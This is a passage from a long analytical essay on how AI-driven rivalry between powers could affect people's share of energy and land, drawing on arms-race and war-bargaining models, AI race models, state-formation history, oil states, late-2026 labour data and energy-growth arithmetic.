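dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which x and y change. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's level, and a and b measure how strongly the cost of each side's own level holds it back. The constants g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead a side to arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

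The race settles down if ab > kl, meaning that the product of the two sides' restraints exceeds the product of their reactions. Suppose the sides are alike, with a and b equal to 2 and g and h equal to 10. If k and l are 1, both sides level off at 10. If k and l are 1.8, they level off at 50. At 2 or above, they never level off. A modest increase in suspicion can therefore have a large effect when a race is close to the threshold.

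Richardson's two sides react without calculating, and he described his equations as showing what people would do if they did not stop to think. But the equations show one way growth could be dangerous. Since a and b represent the burden of paying for arms, machines that made arms cheap would weaken that restraint even if nobody became more hostile.

### A worked contest

The numbers that follow are an illustration and do not estimate anything. They describe rulers who do stop to think.

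Suppose two powers compete for a prize worth 100, and shares are again proportional to spending, so a power that spends x against its rival's y gets x/(x + y) of the prize. Each power gains by spending another unit as long as that unit wins more than one unit of the prize. When both spend x, an extra unit wins 25/x, so each stops at 25. Together they spend 50 to divide 100, wasting an amount equal to half the prize.

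Each power now has 40 units of energy to split between the contest and its own people. Its ruler values each unit that goes to the people at w, on the same scale as the prize. Why w might fall as machines replace workers and soldiers is a separate question. The ruler moves energy into the contest until 25/x drops to w, so the contest takes 25/w units.

In that version, every unit of people's energy is equally valuable, even though the first few units keep people alive and later ones run air conditioners. It is more natural to value people's energy at a × ln(energy), where ln is the natural logarithm. An extra unit is then worth a divided by the number of units people already have, so it is worth a great deal when they have almost none.

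| How the ruler values people's energy | Goes to the contest | Left for people |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1 per unit | 25 | 15 |
| w = 0.8 per unit | 31.3 | 8.7 |
| w = 0.625 per unit or less | 40 | 0 |
| a = 25, logarithm | 20 | 20 |
| a = 5, logarithm | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| a = 1, logarithm | 38.5 | 1.5 |
| Any of these, with an agreed cap of 10 | 10 | 30 |

The result depends on how fast the value of people's first units falls. A ruler with w = 0.625 has no malice and puts a fair value on people's energy, but leaves them none, because the fortieth unit spent on the contest is worth as much as the people's first. With the logarithm, even a ruler who cares very little about people always leaves them some energy, though it may be too little. If people needed 5 units to survive, they would survive under a ruler with a = 5 but starve under one with a = 1.

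The cap leaves people with 30 units, and the powers divide the prize as before. But each ruler is tempted to break it. With w = 1, a ruler's score is its share of the prize plus the value of its people's energy. If both keep to the cap, each scores 80. If one secretly spends 25, it scores about 86 and the other scores 59. If both spend 25, each scores 65. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each ruler scores higher by spending 25 whatever the other does, but both score lower than if they had kept to the cap.

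The size of the prize matters as much as the ruler's feelings. If the prize were worth 160, a ruler with w = 1 would also leave people nothing. More rivals waste more of the prize. With w = 1, three powers spend a total of 67 and four spend 75. But each power spends less than 25, so its people keep slightly more.

How much people get also depends on supply. If each power had 80 units, a ruler with w = 0.625 would still put 40 into the contest, and people would get the other 40. The answer would be different in real life, because the example assumes that people cannot resist or emigrate and that energy spent on them adds nothing to the power's strength.

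### Why a promise to stop may fail

Fearon begins with a puzzle about war that applies equally to racing. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should always be a deal that both prefer to war. Suppose a state has a 60% chance of winning a disputed territory, and each side's losses in a war would equal a tenth of the territory's value. The state should accept any share above 50%, and its opponent should concede up to 70%, so any split between those two figures is better for both than a war.

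One of Fearon's answers is the commitment problem. He compares two states to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who is killed can't retaliate.

An advantage to striking first can produce this problem. In the territorial example, suppose attacking first raised the state's chance of winning to 75% and being attacked first lowered it to 45%. The state would then attack unless it got at least 65% of the territory, but its opponent would concede no more than 55%, so no division would keep both peaceful. Fearon doubts that this often causes a war by itself. He does not find that Europe's leaders thought war inevitable for this reason even in July 1914, when they held extreme views about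 the value of striking first.

Fearon thinks fear of a rival's growth is a more common motive. A rising power cannot credibly promise to keep its demands modest once it is stronger, so its rival may attack early. Fearon argues that the rival does this mainly because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, whether or not it expects to be invaded. German leaders had this worry about Russia before 1914, and it made them readier to risk a war, although Fearon does not think it caused the war on its own.

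Land and resources can be sources of power, and conceding them makes the next demand harder to refuse. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because the Finns believed Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the same mechanism explains all of these cases. The weaker side can offer concessions to keep the peace, but no more than everything it has now plus whatever it can credibly promise later. If power is about to shift so far that the other side won't believe the promise, the offer is too small. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that peace would leave to share.

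In the simplest version of the model, with patient states, a war that would destroy a fifth of what is at stake is rational for a side that expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If the war would destroy only a tenth, a rise of about 11 points is enough.

Fast growth makes this worse because the balance of power can shift a long way in a short time. In a crude model, each of two countries has a chance of winning a war equal to its share of their combined output. If they start out equal and one grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 2%, the faster one takes more than a century to reach 74% of the total. If advanced AI let one double its output every year and the other every two years, the faster one would reach that share in three years. That might be too short to negotiate a single treaty, whereas a century leaves time for many small adjustments.

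*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to the approach of superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives two precedents for the temptation to strike first. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so leaders facing a commitment problem evidently still have some choice.

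Powell adds that states may fight even when the balance of power is not shifting. Deterring a rival means paying for arms indefinitely, so a state may prefer one attempt to remove the threat if it expects that to cost less. An endless contest for energy could create the same temptation.

Fearon also mentions that a rising state can hand over some of the sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked, as European powers did when they let rivals gain territory in compensation. Sharing chips or AI models might serve the same purpose, provided the recipient could not be cut off later.

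### Models of the AI race

Economists and AI researchers have built versions of these games in which moving faster also raises the risk of disaster. These models are relevant to energy because developers move faster by using more computing power, which takes more electricity.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. Extra teams and greater enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks counts for more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger in the model also increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. For example, a team that knows it is slightly behind can tell when cutting a corner would put it in front.

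Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that restraint is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden for a while, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. This is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues conclude about information. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms choose a speed at every moment and can respond to each other, whereas Armstrong and colleagues have each team choose once. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and if the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Real AI developers watch and react to one another, so this model is the better guide to whether to favour openness.

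Fudenberg and Koh's main result is that danger can lead rival firms to restrain themselves without any government. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms keep roughly to the pace of safety research. At intermediate risk, either pattern can sustain itself, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

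*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. In its model, the catastrophe would hit every side, so it doesn't affect when each side decides to move. Only the fear of coming second does. The difference lies in whether one side's restraint makes everyone safer. If a rival will build the dangerous system anyway, a power that slows down only falls behind. But a leader can reduce the danger by slowing down if the danger depends on how far the leader has gone.

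Two other 2026 publications also leave room for agreement. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative dangers such as misuse and proliferation to the game could create conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much rivalry speeds up AI development. In the model, three laboratories divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. When they race, they take 18 months to advance from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

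Each laboratory races partly because it bears only a share of the danger it creates and partly because arriving first improves its odds of winning the prize. Gan finds that most of the pressure to go faster comes from the prize. If one laboratory slows down alone, the others slow down less than it does, and much of the benefit is lost. Each laboratory also races harder when there are more of them.

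Gan's figures come from an illustrative scenario. Gan took two inputs, the 18 months and the 75%, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would devote half their computing power to research. A contest fitted in that way was likely to turn out to be important. The finding that restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule depends less on the exact numbers.

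In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, players hold back only because a disaster would hurt them too. Gan leaves losses to the public out of the laboratories' payoffs, and Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits. A government that cared only about its own survival might slow down to avoid an AI catastrophe but still push up electricity bills or clear a village, since neither would threaten it.

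### Could one country outgrow all the others?

The value of racing depends on whether a lead lasts. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leading country in AI could become economically dominant without attacking anyone. It describes its conclusions as speculative.

Countries that grow at the same steady percentage rate keep their relative sizes. But if machines can do all the work, output can pay for more machines, which produce more output, and the growth rate may rise as an economy gets larger. Suppose each country's growth rate is proportional to its output, and one country starts twice as large as another. When the smaller has grown by a third, the larger has doubled and is three times its size. When the smaller has grown by two-thirds, the larger is six times its size. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI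 to accelerate growth significantly.

Trade weakens the argument. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all other countries traded together, their larger economy would outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need to start with more than half of world output. Forethought considers that plausible, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

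A leading country that cut itself off would also have to rebuild supply chains that now cross many borders, but it might accept the temporary loss if it expected to double its output every year.

Of the objections to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest, Forethought takes copying most seriously. Followers can adopt what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling their best products abroad, and the companies would resist. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so even American AI would probably do much of its manufacturing elsewhere. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on LessWrong replies that leaks would stop once AI systems did the secret work and no people were left to bribe or recruit. Even a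 small country could then outgrow the rest, if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it.

Forethought's other argument is about unclaimed resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone else combined. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the resources in space, because others would see the danger and claim their own share. But resources could make a temporary lead permanent. Technology must eventually reach its limits, and followers would then catch up with a leader that had only better technology, but not with one that had already claimed the solar system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races to grab resources beyond the Earth among the major challenges that advanced AI could bring.

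This is the strongest case that a power which holds back could permanently lose something. It is a weaker reason to fear for people living on land a power wants, since nobody lives in the space between the planets and an AI power that could collect sunlight there would have less use for farmland. But people could still be at risk, because the factories, launch sites and metals would have to come from the Earth first, while the powers were in the greatest hurry.

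### When taking more would stop paying

Leaders may believe they are in a race when they aren't. Jervis describes how a government that knows its intentions are peaceful tends to assume that others know it too, and so reads a rival's response as proof of aggression. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that any country which thought the NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical saying about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Such mistakes are in principle easier to correct than a true prisoner's dilemma, because better information would be enough. Until then, the rivals use as much electricity as they would in a real race. Jervis also warns of the opposite error, as when British leaders in the 1930s were so alert to the risk of provoking an insecure Germany that they misjudged Hitler.

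Deterrence could make further resources almost worthless for security. A state that can destroy any attacker in return doesn't become much safer by doubling its arsenal, so its safety no longer depends on outspending its rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage could similarly defeat any bid for dominance through AI. But it also lists ways AI might undo nuclear deterrence, such as finding hidden submarines or intercepting missiles. And deterrence protects a state's survival without settling who gets the markets or the minerals, so rivals could keep competing for those.

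A decisive lead would end the contest and the pressure to take more because others are taking more. In the worked example, a power with no rival could take the whole prize using only a token amount of energy and leave its people nearly all of their 40 units, even if it valued their energy at only 0.1. The people of the defeated power would be worse off, with no army to protect them from the winner. Before anyone won, the prospect of such a victory would also make the prize larger for every power, and in the example a larger prize leads powers to take more energy from people.

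## Why have states needed their people, and what would AI change?

The worked example assumed that energy spent on people adds nothing to a power's strength. For most of modern history, that would have been wrong. People fought the wars and paid the taxes that funded them, so a ruler who neglected the population risked losing to one who did not. Rivalry between states has therefore often made ordinary people better off.

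### How war made rulers bargain

In Charles Tilly's account of European history, kings needed more money for war than they had. They had to get the rest from merchants, landowners and peasants, who could hide their money, refuse to pay or revolt. Tilly argued in 1985 that where people resisted strongly, rulers won their cooperation by granting rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal, which limited what later rulers could do. In 1297, for instance, Edward I of England needed money for a war in France and had to agree to levy new taxes only with the common consent of the realm.

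Rulers could also use force. Tilly's 1990 book contrasts trading states, which had to bargain with the people who held capital, with states such as Russia, which had little capital to borrow. The tsars gave nobles land in return for service and tied peasants to that land, and a law code of 1649 made the tie permanent. Russia had many military rivals. Rivalry made rulers everywhere try to get more out of their people, but the people gained only where they could withhold what the ruler wanted.

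Tilly saw a modern parallel in governments that got their weapons and training from a foreign patron. These governments had never needed to bargain with their own people in this way, and their armies came to overshadow every other institution. A government that rented its soldiers and clerks from an AI company would be in a similar position.

*War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* argues that leaders gather as many resources as they can, however much foreign competition they face, and that competition speeds up centralisation only where rulers already had reasons to govern directly. If so, a truce between AI powers would not stop their rulers from taking what they could at home. Spruyt, in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, adds that states outside Europe formed much faster and under heavy outside pressure, so they need not follow the European pattern.

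Mass armies gave ordinary people more to bargain with. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage followed the armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 and found that they grew sharply once railways could move and supply them. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), which covers 20 countries over two centuries, Scheve and Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased their top tax rates much more than countries that stayed out. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. They argue that taxes rose because a government could hardly conscript the poor and let the rich keep their war profits. In related work on inheritance taxes, they found that extending the vote had much less effect than mass war.

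Technology began to reduce armies' need for people well before advanced AI. From the late twentieth century, precision weapons let a small force do what had once taken a large one, and armies shrank. Scheve and Stasavage doubt that governments will tax the rich as heavily as they once did without another war of mass mobilisation. But losing the bargaining power they had when armies needed them has not been ruinous for people so far. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and France in 2001, and both have kept large welfare states.

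### Schools for soldiers, schools for obedience

Military rivalry also seems to have helped children get an education. *Education and military rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, 2019) examined 150 years of European data and a larger set of countries since the Second World War, and found that countries invested more in education when they faced military threats. Democracies invested less on average but responded more strongly to a threat. The classic case is France, where many politicians credited the Prussian schoolteacher with Prussia's victory in 1871, and laws of 1881 and 1882 made primary schooling free and compulsory.

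Most European and Latin American states built up primary schooling before they became democracies. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argued in 2022 that elites often did so to teach obedience, especially after a revolt had frightened them. Frederick II of Prussia wanted village schools to teach children enough that they would not steal or murder, but not so much that they would leave for the cities. He approved plans for such schools in 1754, after peasant rebellions and before the Seven Years War, which historians usually credit for the schools.

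Paglayan tested the idea on enrolment records from 40 countries between 1828 and 2015, comparing countries that had a civil war with those that had not. In non-democracies, 20% of children on average were in primary school before the war. Over the next 20 years, that share rose by 11.2 percentage points more than the comparison countries would predict. Banking crises had no such effect, so elites were not simply reacting to any national emergency. After a civil war in 1859, Chile's government concentrated new schooling in the provinces that had rebelled.

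Countries often went through other upheavals around the time of a civil war, so the comparison cannot prove that the wars caused the increase. Enrolment also depends on whether parents send their children. The United States does not fit the pattern either. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* points out that almost all white American men could vote before mass schooling began, that the country never adopted a national curriculum, and that its civil war did not lead to the same kind of state school-building.

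Either explanation supports the worry about AI. A state that educates children to get better soldiers would no longer need their skills if machines could fight and work. A state that educates them to prevent revolts would no longer need their obedience if machines could put down any revolt.

### Which forms of state survive?

"Anarchy as Architect", a 2024 article by MacInnes and colleagues in International Studies Quarterly, turns this history into a general model. In the model, forms of state differ in how well people live under them and how well they compete with other states. Technology determines which forms are possible, and competition removes the weaker ones. Kulveit and colleagues quote the article's conclusion that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

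*The Intelligence Curse* summarises the example of bronze and iron weapons. Bronze made excellent weapons but was scarce, so rulers could equip only a small elite of charioteers, who dominated both the battlefield and the rest of the population. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, power became less centralised and economic inequality fell.

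Some invented scores show how a new technology could make people worse off even though it also makes a better society possible.

| Form of state | Welfare | Competitiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive state | 8 | 6 |
| Automated democracy | 9 | 7 |
| Automated autocracy | 2 | 9 |

Suppose a state survives only if its competitiveness is within 1 point of the best. Before AI, only the inclusive state is possible, and it survives. If AI added only the automated democracy, both would survive, and people in states that switched would be better off. But if AI also adds the automated autocracy, a state needs a competitiveness of at least 8 to survive. Only the autocracy has that, so welfare ends up at 2.

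The autocracy's score of 9 is an assumption. It might score that high if it spent on weapons and data centres what a democracy spends on its people, as in the worked contest. But autocracies punish officials who bring bad news and promote loyal people over able ones. AI might reduce those failings, or it might just carry out a bad leader's orders faster. If the autocracy scored 8, the automated democracy would survive beside it.

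The result is equally sensitive to the survival rule. If states could survive within 2 points of the best, the automated democracy would last, and if the margin were 3 points, the inclusive state would last too.

History since 1945 suggests that a state can be much weaker than its neighbours and still survive. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) finds that half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, but that states have rarely disappeared by conquest since the Second World War. North Vietnam's absorption of the South in 1975 is the main exception. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition restored its independence within seven months. Dozens of poor and badly governed states have survived even though much stronger neighbours had chances to conquer them. Fazal attributes this to a norm against conquest, which the United States did much to uphold.

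A norm like that depends on powerful states being willing to enforce it. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested it severely, and it might not last if the enforcers became automated autocracies. A state can also change its form without losing its independence. Fazal finds that invaders since 1945 have tended to replace governments instead of annexing land. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without being invaded, after decades of falling behind economically.

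Leaders may also copy a rival long before anyone threatens to conquer them. *Technological Change and the International System* examines two hundred years of technology adoption and finds that countries adopt new technology faster when power is spread among more rivals, because leaders fear becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion. The same fear can help win domestic arguments. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that officials who treat AI as a strategic technology can portray anyone who wants to replace workers more slowly as weakening the country. But a country can copy a rival's technology without copying its politics. Japan and West Germany competed very successfully as democracies after 1945.

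Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists three things that could each in principle stop competition from producing a future almost nobody would choose: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defence. Nuclear deterrence already gives some states that defensive advantage. As long as it holds, a democracy with nuclear weapons could fall well behind an automated autocracy without being conquered. The claim that only the autocracy would last therefore assumes much harsher competition than states have faced since 1945.

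### Money, soldiers and work

Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that the powerful look after people because people bring them money and can threaten their hold on power. They expect AI that replaces labour to weaken both reasons. *Gradual Disempowerment* reaches a similar conclusion by examining the main things states get from their citizens.

Tax is the easiest of these to measure. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, and most of the rest came from taxes on what people earned and bought. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for when AI companies supply a similar share. A government in that position would gain little by educating people or supporting them between jobs. They think the effect could be stronger than in oil states, which have a reason to prepare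 their people for other work because oil runs out. Rivalry would make this worse, since a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind one that let them reinvest the money.

But a government that lived on AI revenue would still depend on the owners of AI companies. In Tilly's terms, the ruler would bargain with them instead of with the population. Jean-Paul Carvalho, an Oxford economist quoted in National Technology News' *Oxford professor warns some AI risks are 'flying under the radar'*, expects the AI sector to become critical to state finances and its winners to gain influence through lobbying.

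According to Kulveit and colleagues, soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways. If it badly mistreats the groups they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. In May 1989, a Chinese general refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government used other units, which opened fire in June. That October, East German forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 protesters march. Replacing soldiers and police with machines that never refused orders would remove a safeguard that has sometimes failed but has also ended dictatorships. Better surveillance could also let a state break up a protest movement before it grew strong.

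Work gives people an income as well as the power to strike. Wages and benefits have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%, so people decide much of what the economy produces. If they stopped earning, they would lose much of that influence unless they had savings or someone gave them money. Kulveit and colleagues add that the shift away from human workers can begin before AI can do their work. If students and employers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in learning it. The shortage of skilled people then strengthens the case for automation.

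One remedy is for the state to tax AI and pay people from the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could work economically, but warn that it would shift the burden of protecting people onto politics. People who once funded the state would rely on it for their income, which would give it leverage over them.

Public pensions show that a state can support people whose labour it does not need. Rich countries spend roughly 8% of national income on them, almost all of it for people who have stopped working and will never serve in an army. But retired people vote, and today's workers expect to retire, so this support might not continue if hardly anyone worked and elections no longer affected who governed.

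### What oil states show

Oil states offer the closest real test of what happens when rulers do not need their people's money. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil money let governments keep taxes low and spending high, it paid for stronger security forces, and it let countries grow rich without the changes in education and work that tend to make people demand a say in government. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross reported that oil states in the developing world were 50% more likely than others to have autocratic governments and more than twice as likely to have civil wars.

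Comparing countries with one another can mislead, however, because a repressive government may keep a country from developing other industries and so leave it reliant on oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed each country over time, in many cases from before it produced any oil. They found no sign that growing reliance on oil or minerals made countries less democratic in the long run; if anything, it made them more democratic.

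Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long series mixed two periods. Foreign companies took most of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries. Once they allowed for that change, Andersen and Ross found that oil had hindered moves to democracy since about 1980. The disagreement is partly about how long a period to study, but their explanation fits the theory well, because oil would not free a ruler from needing taxpayers until the ruler received the money from it.

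AI revenue now goes mainly to private companies and their investors, which is closer to how oil revenue was divided before the 1970s. A government that owned its country's leading AI company, or took most of its profits, would resemble the oil states of the 1980s.

Oil's effect on a country also depends on its political institutions. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades, with honest officials and working courts, before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. But Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs their work. Its example therefore shows that a democracy can manage a windfall, but not how one would fare if it stopped needing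 workers.

The Gulf monarchies come closer to that condition. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work. Citizens pay no personal income tax, and the state offers them government jobs, housing and free health care. The rulers barely need the citizens' labour and do not need their taxes, yet they have made many citizens well off. Migrants have far fewer rights. These countries depend on their work, but employers can easily replace individual workers and send them home, so each worker has little bargaining power.

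Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently two autocrats with similar resources can treat their people. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each kept the same ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same years, and most of its people stayed very poor while the president's circle kept the money. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, explain the difference by the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion and built a welfare state partly to prevent another. Saudi Arabia similarly announced about $130 billion of extra spending in early 2011, when uprisings were spreading across the Arab world.

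Drago and Laine do not think fear of revolt would protect people under advanced AI. A ruler could withdraw concessions once the danger had passed, and surveillance and cheap drones might stop it from returning. The first objection looks weaker than the second, because Oman's welfare state has survived for half a century since its rebellion ended in the mid-1970s. But every oil state has needed people for its army, so the history of these states cannot show what a ruler would do with nothing to fear from the population.

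The evidence on oil therefore supports a modest version of premise 4. Rulers who need their people less seem to allow them less political power, at least since the 1970s. Whether these rulers also leave their people poor varies greatly by country.

### How much do states still need people in late 2026?

AI can now do a good deal of paid work, especially in software. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and on METR's largely software tasks it has been doubling every 3.6 months. A model that fails half the time still needs someone to check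 its work, but checking can take far fewer people than doing the work did.

The job market has changed much less. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That compares with roughly 160 million jobs in the United States.

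Layoff counts leave out people whom companies never hired. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The report names AI as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and heavy hiring just after the pandemic could also explain some of the gap. Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would equal about 1% of American jobs.

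The United States also still relies on its people for tax revenue. Income and payroll taxes on individuals supplied more than four-fifths of federal revenue in 2024, and corporate taxes about a tenth. By the measure Drago and Laine propose, the country is nowhere near an oil state. Armies still need people too. By 2025 drones accounted for much of the killing in Ukraine, but both sides were still short of infantry.

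Forecasters disagree sharply about how long this will last. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, which supplied two of the inputs to Gan's model, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All of the update's forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a milestone that sounds easier, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert put it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) in 2047, assuming it comes this century.

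The panel answered in April and May, before the AI Futures Project shortened its own forecasts because of evidence that AI was already speeding up one company's research. That is a reason to give the later dates less weight, but faster research in one company is weak evidence about how soon a whole economy could run without people. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that current models differ widely even on how vulnerable each occupation is to AI.

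A government's need for people would also fall more slowly than AI's abilities rise. The panel's milestone excludes builders, nurses, electricians and infantry because their work is largely physical. A state that could replace every accountant with AI would still need these workers, and would still have to consider their opinion of it.

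## Is there enough energy and land for both people and machines?

Even an AI power that no longer needed people would gain little by taking their energy and land if it could get all it wanted elsewhere. At present it could, because grid shortages come from slow construction and the Earth receives thousands of times more energy from the sun than people use. But an industry that keeps doubling in size can quickly use up even a huge surplus.

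### Counting in doublings

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts. The table shows how many times their use would have to double to match some larger quantities. A terawatt (TW) is 1,000 gigawatts.

| | Average power | Doublings from data centres' use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
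| All the world's electricity | 3.6 TW | 6.0 |
| All human energy use | 19 TW | 8.4 |
| Enough new heat to add 1 watt per square metre of the Earth | 510 TW | 13.2 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 173,000 TW | 21.6 |

Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026) gives the electricity total, which the think tank Ember compiled. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, report that the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, which works out at 19 TW. The figure for sunlight comes from the US Department of Energy (2016). The Energy Institute, a professional body, counts 788 terawatt-hours for data centres, but starting from that figure would reduce the number of doublings by less than one.

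If data centres' electricity use kept doubling about every five years, the pace the IEA projects to 2030, it would match the whole world's current electricity use in about 30 years and the energy of all the sunlight reaching the Earth in a little over a century. If it doubled every year, it would reach those levels in 6 years and 22 years. No industry could keep that up, but the comparison shows that the speed of growth matters much more than the exact size of the surplus.

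Korinek and Stiglitz wrote in 2017 that people use about 0.1% of the energy the Earth receives from the sun. That looks about ten times too high, since people use 19 TW and the Earth receives 173,000 TW, which makes the share 0.011%. They may have meant a narrower comparison. Penn State's *Solar Energy Potential and Utilization* puts human energy use at just under 0.1% of the sunlight that panels could harvest on land. Correcting a tenfold error adds only a little over three doublings to how far energy use could grow before it equaled the sunlight the Earth receives.

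Heat would become a problem long before sunlight ran short. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but fossil fuels, nuclear power and sunlight beamed from space all add extra heat. The Earth's surface is about 510 trillion square metres, so 510 TW of extra heat would add 1 watt per square metre.

By the usual estimates of how the climate responds, an extra watt per square metre would eventually warm the planet by about three-quarters of a degree Celsius. Incoming sunlight averages 340 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere, according to HHMI's *Solar Energy Reaches Earth*, but greenhouse gases and other human influences have added only about 3 watts so far. Total human energy use would reach one watt per square metre in fewer than five doublings.

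### How fast could automated industry double?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) suggests that fully automated industry could double its output every few years or even every few months. In one of its examples, automated factories can build an equal number of new ones in two years. If three-quarters of the factories build more factories and the rest make other things, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years.

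*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) instead uses US government data on what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it has. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means advanced AI.) If robots do all the work, growth depends on how fast factories, machines and power stations can produce more of themselves.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a longer version of the calculation, adds obstacles one at a time. These figures assume that plants run around the clock except for normal maintenance.

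| What the calculation includes | Years for output to double |
|---|---|
| Free labour, with everything reinvested | 0.8 |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and a switch away from fossil fuels | 1.0 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 1.2 |
| Some output going to consumption, as in a standard model of saving | 2.2 |

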